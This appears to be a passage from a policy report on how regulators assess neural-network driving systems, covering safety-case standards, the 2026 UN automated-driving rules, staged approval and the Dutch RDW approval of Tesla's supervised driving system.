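UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, appeared in 2020. It sets out what a safety case has to cover, with long lists of hazards and mistakes that the company must either address or justify leaving out. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular road tests. Companies must also back their claims with measurements and keep taking them after release. The company with the night-time claim would have to keep measuring how often its network misses pedestrians. If the rate rose above 1 in 1,000, the safety case would be wrong and the company would have to revise it, even if nobody had been hurt.

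ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, treats training and test data as parts that engineers have to design. Before collecting any data, they would write down what it must contain, such as minimum numbers of pedestrians in each level of light, in dark and bright clothing, and standing, crouching or using wheelchairs. They would then work out which failures a gap in the data could cause, and check for those failures during testing and after release.

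AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the engineers produce a record and a piece of the argument. They must show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they must keep the verification data from the people who train the network, who might otherwise adjust it until it passed. An engineer who followed AMLAS carefully would probably have noticed at the data stage that a network can't find the pedestrians it misses.

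After a company retrains its network, these documents help it work out which evidence it has to replace. That includes the 3,000 encounters and the simulations, because they describe the old network.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, warns that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 "remain difficult to apply consistently" to complex systems that learn from data. It also describes attempts to give AI its own safety integrity levels. But an assessor still has to decide how many examples of wheelchair users are enough, and these methods are easiest to apply to a component with a clear job, such as a pedestrian detector. An end-to-end network has no separate detector, so the company has to state its requirements in terms of how the car drives.

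### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions with a shared technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, where a public authority must approve a design before anyone can sell it. These countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

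UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both versions apply to systems at level 3 and above. Each system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). For approval, the company with the night-time claim would need an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It would also submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks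 and public roads.

The company would also have to show that its simulator and other test environments are credible. This matters because the obstacle detector that Cercola and colleagues trained in one simulator stopped working in another. Once on sale, the company's cars would record safety-relevant data, and it would have to monitor their performance and report significant events.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that neither version depends on a single pass mark. The drafting group's co-chair from Japan told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

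Much therefore depends on assessors, and the draft guidance leaves them a lot to decide. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises several proposals for the guidance. Assessors would judge whether the tests cover enough by considering the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the scenario types and the traffic rules, since none of these is sufficient alone. They could add confirmatory tests, including simulated ones, inside the car's operating conditions, at their limits or beyond them. Companies that carry out tests would not need laboratory accreditation.

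The manufacturer would also explain how it had applied the standard of a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which no single approach is considered better than the others. That freedom is reasonable while experts disagree, but it lets a company choose the comparison that makes its system look best. The human injury-crash rates that Waymo and the IIHS use for San Francisco differ by a factor of five, so an assessor who accepted the company's choice without question could approve a much worse system.

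In September, Britain also listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

### What the rules ask about the network itself

The main UN requirements concern the behaviour of the whole driving system and the conduct of its maker. A company can meet them without understanding how its network works internally, just as a carmaker can show that its brakes work without explaining friction at the level of atoms.

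The rules come closest to requiring an explanation of how a network works after a test car crashes. Under one proposal for the guidance, a company would have to find the root cause of a collision during its own road tests or the assessor's confirmatory tests. If the driving system had contributed, the company would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. This could be hard for the maker of an end-to-end system. In October 2026 Japan told the drafting group that such systems offer limited visibility into their decisions, and that investigators have trouble reproducing their behaviour and finding root causes. A company might need methods like those Cercola and colleagues used to find out why Alpamayo failed to brake, though it would not have to explain everything its network does.

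Regulators are still deciding whether learned software needs rules of its own. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations wanted to clarify the draft template's statement on the use of AI, according to the title of their paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a separate UN group on AI because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). A year later Sweden's representative was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI.

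The group's April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage, and matches them to parts of ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks (summary in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group has until June 2027 to submit its formal document.

Japan has proposed moving more slowly on end-to-end systems by first identifying the problems, then discussing whether these systems need specific requirements, and only then amending the rules. The mandate for the next round of drafting, which runs until January 2029, requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. That makes a ban on a particular type of network unlikely, though the drafters could still ask for evidence that is harder to supply for end-to-end systems.

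The Netherlands has suggested regulating the company's procedures instead. The company would have to run an AI management system, with controls on data, training, testing, software changes and monitoring. Regulators would avoid AI-specific product tests and would not have to reapprove each updated model. Approving every minor update would be slow and could delay urgent repairs. But Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a repair, despite the company's elaborate release process. An authority that stopped testing updated products would depend on the company to notice such failures.

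The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, wants more than the UN rules require. Its *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends designing AI systems to explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. Such explanations would help investigators, but Alpamayo's written reasons often didn't match its driving, so a regulator who required explanations would also have to test whether they were true. ITF's recommendations on data are easier to apply. ITF wants authorities to be able to check training data for bias and errors, and companies to report safety incidents along with the distances their cars have driven.

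Documentation can also get lost between companies. British officials have considered how authorities might approve driving software separately from the car, which would save suppliers from repeated audits when they sell to several carmakers. But the officials warned that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could be unclear. A carmaker that moved the camera or fitted weaker brakes would need to know which parts of the supplier's evidence for the night-time claim no longer applied.

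### Europe's laboratory on the road

The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) relies heavily on traffic scenarios, chosen to suit the vehicle's intended use. (The EU's general AI law leaves most of the detailed requirements for vehicles to vehicle law.)

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, examines how this regulation deals with opacity. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of it: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the skill to read them, and learned systems are too complex for even experts to follow. He adds a fourth, that a car's behaviour emerges from its encounters with other people and things on an open road. Fully understanding a network's mechanisms would not remove that uncertainty, because its makers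 still couldn't predict everything the car would meet. This is another reason to read the bar as requiring documentation of behaviour.

According to Eriksson, the regulation responds in three ways. It restricts vehicles to set operating conditions, tests the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how each component works, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. Testing therefore continues after public use begins. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Authorities and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the vehicles are on sale, and the public become subjects in an experiment that keeps being extended.

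He is right about where the uncertainty goes, but no approval process could have resolved all of it beforehand. The regulation, as published in 2022, suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it had met the target. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A regulator who required that evidence before approval would in effect be imposing a ban, because companies would have no practical way to meet the requirement.

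Eriksson's analysis gives a better argument for running the experiment properly. Medical researchers decide in advance how many people to expose, what to measure and when to stop, and a regulator can do the same with cars. Regulation 185 covers measurement through its reporting requirements, but even a long list of reports protects people only if an authority has decided which results would make it act.

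### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls afterwards. No federal safety standard for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must report certain crashes, and states such as California require permits, but federal law doesn't require a safety case before a company puts a driverless car on the road. Waymo, Aurora and Zoox have developed safety cases without such a requirement.

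The United States supported the UN rules, however, and could adopt them. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft template was feasible, whether it conflicted with existing American standards and how it might affect innovation. Countries that have signed the agreement behind the template are expected to start adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why they can't.

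NHTSA has since taken a softer approach. On 31 July it opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, testing, remote assistance and monitoring after release. The comment period lasts a year and the agency may extend it, but it is already removing equipment rules written for human drivers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative explained in January that the country's national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. Detailed rules help different assessors reach the same decision and make it harder for a company to choose a flattering comparison. But they can also encourage companies to prepare for the test. ITF warns that manufacturers may tune their cars to known scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep changing the scenarios and choose some at random.

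### Approval in stages

In 2017, the Carnegie Mellon philosophers David Danks and Alex John London proposed approving autonomous systems in stages, as in drug trials. They argued that fixed standards suit machines whose correct behaviour engineers can specify in advance, but not systems whose behaviour depends heavily on the situation. A developer would start with simulations and controlled settings, move to a few real environments under close supervision, and gain permission for wider use as the evidence grew. Monitoring would continue after full approval, as it does for drugs.

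An early stage on public roads could be small. One hundred cars driving 50,000 miles each would cover 5 million miles in a year. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers in its cities would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance. A regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence that the cars were safer than human drivers could let the company expand if the cars had 11 or fewer. Cars as safe as Waymo's would pass easily, with three or four.

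The same stage would show almost nothing about deaths, because human drivers would cause an average of only 0.06 deaths over 5 million miles. The death rate would remain uncertain long after the company reached the last stage.

A more serious objection is that companies keep retraining their networks, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials. A regulator could require each major update to go through a small fleet first. But detecting a doubling of Waymo's injury-crash rate takes about 13 million miles of driving, and a fleet of 100 cars would need more than two and a half years to cover that distance. By then the company would have replaced the software several times.

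Near misses are more frequent than crashes and could give an earlier warning. In October, the European Commission reported to the UN drafting group on tests using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88 percent of the time. This result is promising, but it doesn't show that the measure would predict crashes by driverless cars, which may fail without following anyone too closely. For updates, a small fleet would have to supplement, not replace, repeated simulations and guard tests.

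Staging also takes money and time. Waymo could repeat a 5-million-mile stage in just over a week, but a start-up with 20 cars would need five years. A regulator could partly solve this by requiring fewer miles for a narrower permission, such as driving in one district in dry weather. This fits Danks and London's proposal well, since it links each permission to the contexts in which the developer has evidence.

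### A graded scheme

The table below, which no authority has adopted, combines these ideas and applies them to the four places a network can occupy in a car.

| Level of control | Evidence required | Who checks it | What would withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | Rates of missed and false detections by type of object, light and weather, on data the developers never saw | An outside test laboratory | More errors in use than the company declared |
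| Proposing a plan to a checker | The guard's rules, assumptions and shared components; how often it misses dangerous plans; tests of situations its rules don't cover | An independent assessor who can read and test the guard's code | The guard misses a danger it should catch, or rejections rise sharply after an update |
| Commanding under a human supervisor | The network's errors for each condition; how often ordinary drivers catch them; tests of whether drivers keep watching | The approval authority, using the raw data on interventions | Drivers fail to catch more errors than the company declared |
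| Commanding alone | A full safety case; closed-loop tests that include secret scenarios; results from each stage for each city and condition | The approval authority and an independent assessor, both with the raw data | The company misses a stage's target, can't explain a serious crash, fails to repair a known fault or hides data |

The requirements become stricter when fewer safeguards can stop a mistake. The evidence required should also depend on how much harm the vehicle could do. A suitcase-sized delivery vehicle travelling at walking pace doesn't need the same safety case as a lorry on a motorway.

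An authority could withdraw permission for only certain roads and times. Suppose a fleet has a good injury record but its cars keep passing stopped school buses even after a repair. The authority could ban them from driving near schools when buses run, and lift the ban once the cars had stopped correctly for, say, 3,000 buses in a row. This would give the company a strong reason to fix the fault. The authority would have to define such limits before it gave permission, because otherwise it would be under pressure to overreact after a bad crash or to do nothing after several quiet years.

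Under this scheme, a network's behaviour is well documented when an outside assessor can use the company's raw data to reproduce the network's failure rates in each condition where the company wants it to drive. The company must also have listed the known failures, explained what protects people from each one, and stated in advance which results would prove its claims wrong. No one would have to understand every weight in the network. Successful demonstrations alone would not be enough, however many the company provided.

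### What an audit can and can't do

A company can complete all these documents without making its cars safer. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the safety case with the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, left many hazards open, and misjudged the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft.

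People could make the same mistake with a driverless fleet that has a good record. If everyone already believes the cars are safe, engineers will look for evidence that supports the claims and assessors will be slow to question it. The Nimrod case also shows that an independent adviser has to do the work, not just be appointed, and has to be free to refuse approval.

A good auditor can run checks that a company might not run on itself. For the night-time pedestrian claim, the auditor could draw recordings at random and count the people the network missed. The auditor could also choose test scenarios the company has never seen, follow ten reported faults to see whether the repairs worked, and ask the engineers privately what worries them. An audit is also well suited to finding organisational failures, which Britain has suggested adding to the UN group's catalogue of AI risks. These include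 a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it.

It is much less likely to find a hazard that nobody has thought of. Assessors may also lack the necessary skill. ITF notes that the expertise is concentrated in private companies, and approval authorities have admitted they don't know how to audit AI development. Assessors who depend on the company for their next contract may also hesitate to fail it, which is a reason to have the authority choose the assessor and the company only pay.

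Documents and official tests can mislead even an honest authority. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions only while it was running. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A neural network could also perform better in the official test than on the road, without anyone intending to cheat, if its makers kept training it on scenarios like those in the test. Keeping the test scenarios secret reduces this risk, but authorities also need independent data from cars in normal use.

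In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Avenoso (2026), who heads the European Transport Safety Council, says Europe doesn't yet collect enough of that data. He is concerned about new driver assistance systems that can steer, brake and overtake without direct input from the driver, and argues that Europe has relaxed many of the limits on them without improving the way it monitors their safety. The new UN rules on automated driving don't apply to these level 2 systems, so their makers don't have to produce the safety case that those rules require. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised system under separate rules, which rely on the driver to catch the network's mistakes.

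## Relying on a human supervisor: the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

A carmaker that can't prove its neural network is safe can ask a human driver to supervise it. Only the loose reading of the proposed bar would allow this, and the choice between the loose and strict readings depends largely on how reliably people catch a network's errors. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, decided that Tesla's customers could catch them reliably enough.

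### Why a better network gets a worse supervisor

The rate of uncorrected dangerous errors is the network's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the driver misses. Suppose a poor network makes a dangerous error every 1,000 km, and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, misses one in 1,000. One error then goes uncorrected every million kilometres. A later version makes a dangerous error only every 100,000 km, but its driver has gone months without seeing one and misses one in ten. The rate of uncorrected errors is the same, even though the network makes errors a hundred times less often.

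Those figures are invented, but experiments support the pattern. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught 82 percent of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well either way, so much of the trouble came from having other tasks.

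Drivers on ordinary roads also pay less attention as they get used to these systems. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. By the end, those whose Volvo could centre itself in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the volunteers were driving their own everyday journeys.

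A camera that watches the driver's eyes can limit this, but it can't tell whether the driver has understood what is ahead, as Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo showed on a test track in 2018. Their drivers supervised a very reliable system for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the system would not avoid. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. People may be more trusting on a test track than in traffic, but the result is a serious problem for any approval that relies on monitoring the driver's gaze.

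Drivers who understand the danger still need time to act. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. In that time a car travels 38 metres at 50 km/h and 75 metres at 100 km/h. In many such studies the car sounds an alarm to start the handover, but a network that has mistaken a child in a yellow raincoat for a road sign gives no alarm, so the driver has to notice the mistake first.

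Some drivers stop watching altogether. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, but they come from the United States, where Tesla had already recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make drivers pay more attention.

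### Does the assistance prevent crashes?

Cars with this kind of assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, so to find out what the assistance adds, researchers have to compare them with cars that have only those crash-avoidance features. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW models in 2024 and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That research is central to *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter to RDW from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an umbrella group of road safety organisations.

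The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, reached a similar view in March 2026 after two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

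One likely reason is that supervised driving relies on a person to watch for the machine's mistakes, which people are bad at. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine does the monitoring, which boredom doesn't affect.

A lack of evidence for a benefit isn't evidence of harm, and the systems in the 2024 research did much less than Tesla's. A network that made very few mistakes could more than compensate for an inattentive driver. But RDW's statement that Tesla's system makes a "positive contribution" to road safety applies to correct use, which requires the driver to keep paying attention. RDW has also become more cautious in comparing the system with other driver assistance systems. In April it called Tesla's system safer than the others because of its strict monitoring of the driver, but by June it was calling it "at least as safe". If the other systems prevent no extra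 crashes, being as safe as they are wouldn't show that Tesla's system prevents any.

### Which law the approval rests on

RDW approved the system, then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), on 10 April. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grip it at once. Sensors check where drivers are looking and whether their hands are available. Drivers who keep ignoring warnings temporarily lose access to the system.

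Accounts of the approval's legal basis differ. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, writes that RDW approved the system under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems of this type. According to ETSC, RDW used an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, found in Article 39 of the EU's main vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858. Jakobi reconciles the two accounts in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, writing that Tesla's system needs the exemption because it does not fully comply with Regulation 171, and that the European Commission is examining whether it offers an equivalent level of safety.

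An exemption under Article 39 better explains the approval. RDW's April explanation mentions the article only in connection with Ford, but the procedure it describes for Tesla matches it, with an approval valid at first in one country, an application to the Commission and a vote by the member states. Regulation 171 remains the benchmark. In its letter, ETSC asked RDW whether the parts of the system that don't conflict with the regulation had met its current requirements.

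Tesla's system combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, both in cities and on rural roads. ETSC says this goes beyond what even the next version of Regulation 171 allows. The rules that the system breaks exist partly to keep the driver involved, so RDW had to be satisfied that monitoring the driver would achieve this equally well.

### What 24 million kilometres can establish

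RDW's investigation was substantial. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. It presumably drove only a small part of that distance itself, since covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW says it checked whether the data were complete and accurate and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

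After the approval, nearly 40,000 cars with the system drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW gave this figure in June, when the system had been on Dutch roads for roughly ten weeks.

This distance is far too short to say anything useful about deaths. Around 680 people a year die on Dutch roads, where motor vehicles cover roughly 140 billion km, so the rate is about 5 deaths per billion kilometres. At that rate, 24 million km would bring an average of 0.12 deaths, and ordinary drivers would have an 89 percent chance of covering the distance without one. By the rule of three, a record with no deaths shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 24 million km, or 125 per billion. That is 25 times the Dutch rate. Tesla's cars would need 600 million km without a death to get the limit down to the Dutch rate, which would take almost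 five years at the pace of those first ten weeks. (The Dutch figure includes cyclists who died without a car being involved, so a fair comparison would take even longer.)

We could learn much more about ordinary crashes from the record, but only if RDW defined a "relevant incident". American figures give a rough idea of what to expect.

| Event | Rate for human drivers | Average number in 24 million km | What a count of zero would mean |
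|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 per billion km (Netherlands) | 0.12 | Almost nothing |
| Crash that sets off the car's own airbag | 1 per million miles (US) | 15 | Strong evidence of a low crash rate |
| Crash that police record | 4 per million miles (US) | 60 | A result almost too good to believe |

Dutch roads are safer than American ones, and Teslas are newer than most cars. But even at a tenth of the American crash rate, the cars would have had about six police-recorded crashes, if only because other drivers ran into them. So RDW probably counts only certain kinds of incident, perhaps those the system caused. It also doesn't say whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. The claim could be impressive or mean very little, depending on how RDW defines an incident.

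The average car had driven only 600 km, which is perhaps a dozen hours of driving. In the month-long trial with the Volvos, drivers became less attentive as they got used to the system, so supervision may work best in the first weeks. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed overreliance after weeks and months of use. RDW has temporarily made Tesla report every month instead of every year, which should help answer that question if the reports cover how attentive drivers are.

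### Professional drivers and honking horns

Evidence from before the approval has another weakness if it comes from unusually good supervisors. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a European study that Tesla distributed to regulators. In it, Tesla compared its own professional engineering drivers, who used the system, with ordinary owners, who drove manually. Because engineers know how the network tends to fail and watching it is their job, their results show little about how well a commuter would supervise it.

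The study also covered too little driving to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead counted behaviour such as honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and how seldom drivers used their indicators. Honking is a poor warning sign of crashes, and hard braking is a reasonable one, although its link to crashes is uncertain. All seven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

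RDW's own comparison has a similar design. It compares test vehicles that have the system with recent Teslas that don't. Using recent Teslas avoids one fault in the company's American statistics, which compared its cars with much older ones. But RDW has not said who drove the test vehicles or what it measured. It also has not published how often the network made a dangerous error, or how often ordinary owners caught one in time.

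### How Tesla dealt with its examiner

Emails that Reuters obtained also raise doubts about the review. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. The following April, Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. A week later, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present, and RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely.

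Companies often complain about bills, and watching a test by video isn't necessarily worse than watching it from beside the track. RDW told Reuters that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. An exchange about Tesla's over-the-air software updates is harder to dismiss. When Tesla resisted a meeting about them, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details" and didn't question the quality of the process. Since earlier tests are weak evidence of how a retrained network will behave, the process for checking updates deserved at least as much attention as the car on RDW's test track.

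Tesla had also sent RDW a link to its disputed American safety figures. RDW says it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics (Reuters, *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026), and it denies that Tesla misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). None of this proves that RDW reached the wrong conclusion, but it does make it more important that someone else can check it.

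### What other countries objected to

Several Nordic authorities were sceptical from the start. electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* reports that officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway worried about the name "Full Self-Driving", the system's tendency to exceed speed limits and its performance on icy roads. Even thorough tests in the Netherlands might include very little of the ice that Finnish drivers may face for months every year. RDW says it tested in extreme weather but doesn't specify which kinds.

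Besides overreliance, ETSC points to two open NHTSA investigations in the United States. One concerns whether the system detects that its cameras can't see properly and warns the driver. The other began with more than 50 reports of traffic violations, some involving red lights. Drivers have also filmed the system crossing solid lane markings on Dutch roads. RDW responds to the American cases by saying that European cars run different software, so the versions are not directly comparable. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to favourable American evidence, including the millions of miles Tesla often cites.

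Other states nevertheless followed the Dutch quickly. Under the exemption, each can accept the provisional approval on its own territory before the EU votes. Lithuania was the first to do so and Estonia the second, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium confirmed its recognition on 10 June. Denmark approved the system the same day, despite its earlier doubts. The country's motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, though ETSC (2026) doesn't describe the error. Italy is the most populous country to have recognised the approval. Jakobi counts twelve recognitions in all.

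The larger countries that held back, including France and Germany, won some changes after pressing Tesla to monitor drivers more strictly and to limit how far above the speed limit a driver could set the car to travel. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the maximum fell from 50 percent over the limit to 10 percent. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the top speed setting from 75 km/h to 55, which shortens the stopping distance from about 54 metres to 31, assuming a half-second response and wet-road braking of 5 m/s². According to Jakobi, the setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel when travelling above 130 km/h.

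RDW had concluded that the system met the applicable requirements before Tesla made these changes. The other authorities asked for the changes after looking at how the car behaved, which did not require access to the network's weights. This is some evidence that wider scrutiny makes these systems safer.

### Two cars that stopped on the motorway

At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. An articulated lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup truck hit it from behind, and its driver died too. According to Popa, the news site Electrek matched these crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla confirmed that a driver assistance system was engaged.

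The public can't tell from the published crash reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla classified the description of each crash, the software version and the field on the system's operating area as confidential business information, and those parts are blacked out. The network might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the car might have stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and wasn't responding. Engineers should look at the network in the first case and at the fallback in the second.

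It isn't clear whether the cars were running Full Self-Driving or Tesla's older Autopilot. Both cars were 2020 models, while the European approval covers cars with newer hardware, so the crashes are weak evidence about the system RDW approved. They are better evidence about supervision, because an attentive driver has several seconds to press the accelerator when a car slows to a stop for no reason. In both Florida and Arizona, whatever the cause, the supervising driver did not get the car moving again in time.

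### Who gets to read the file

RDW also keeps most of its own review confidential. In April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a document about the system, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Popa writes that RDW sealed the file at Tesla's request. RDW disputes this and says it decided to do so itself, to protect Tesla's secrets. It also says that it issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information in every one, and that it is as open as type-approval law allows.

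Some secrecy is reasonable. A competitor could learn a lot from Tesla's training methods, and companies might tell regulators less if they expected the information to become public. But publishing the rate at which drivers intervene on rural roads, the results of tests on the driver monitoring and the meaning of "relevant incidents" would not help anyone copy the network. Drug companies have secrets too, and the European Medicines Agency still publishes an assessment report for each medicine it approves, after removing commercially confidential information.

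The system's behaviour may be well documented to RDW. If its file contains the network's error rates in each condition and the share of errors that ordinary drivers catch, RDW could even have met the demanding standard for a network under human supervision. But outsiders cannot confirm that the file contains these figures, so the behaviour is not documented to the public. ETSC's Frank Mütze told Reuters that people have to trust that the authority has "done their homework".

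RDW has given some other governments information, which regulators in six countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release. But when RDW first presented the system to the EU's committee of national vehicle experts, at a closed meeting in May, the agenda allowed it 20 minutes. This was later extended to an hour, which is still not long to explain 18 months of testing. A Greek regulator who supported approval cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a large drop in accidents, and the transport ministry wouldn't say whether the data came from Tesla. Officials who struggle to get the evidence may rely on the company's advertising instead.

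Drivers have an even better claim to the information. Under this approval they are the safety check, and they would do the job better if they knew which mistakes to expect. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal. Knowing that is more useful to an owner than a general instruction to stay alert. Tesla's customers get a camera that checks whether their eyes are open, but an engineer designing an automatic safety check would insist on seeing the network's known failures first.

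Sharing information also matters after a crash. Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate a failure in one country and publish the findings for the rest. RDW told a meeting in July that if something happened in another state that had accepted the approval, it would discuss it with that state's authorities. That may work well between two cooperative agencies, but other countries whose cars run the same software would have to rely on being told.

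### The vote in December

The committee could vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. It did not vote at two earlier meetings, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission postponed the next meeting from 1 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

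France, until recently one of the main critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes. Its transport ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. Even if every country that has accepted the system at home votes yes, Tesla will need at least one more. Germany had not recognised the approval by early December. According to Jakobi, the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and a letter from the Commission says everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary before the system can go on sale across Europe.

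If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions lapse after six months. If it approves the system, the Commission would, according to ETSC, have to work to bring Regulation 171 into line with what it had authorised, under Article 40 of the same EU law. Hands-off driving in cities could then become an ordinary feature that any carmaker can apply to sell. The only full account of the evidence for that change would be in RDW's confidential file.
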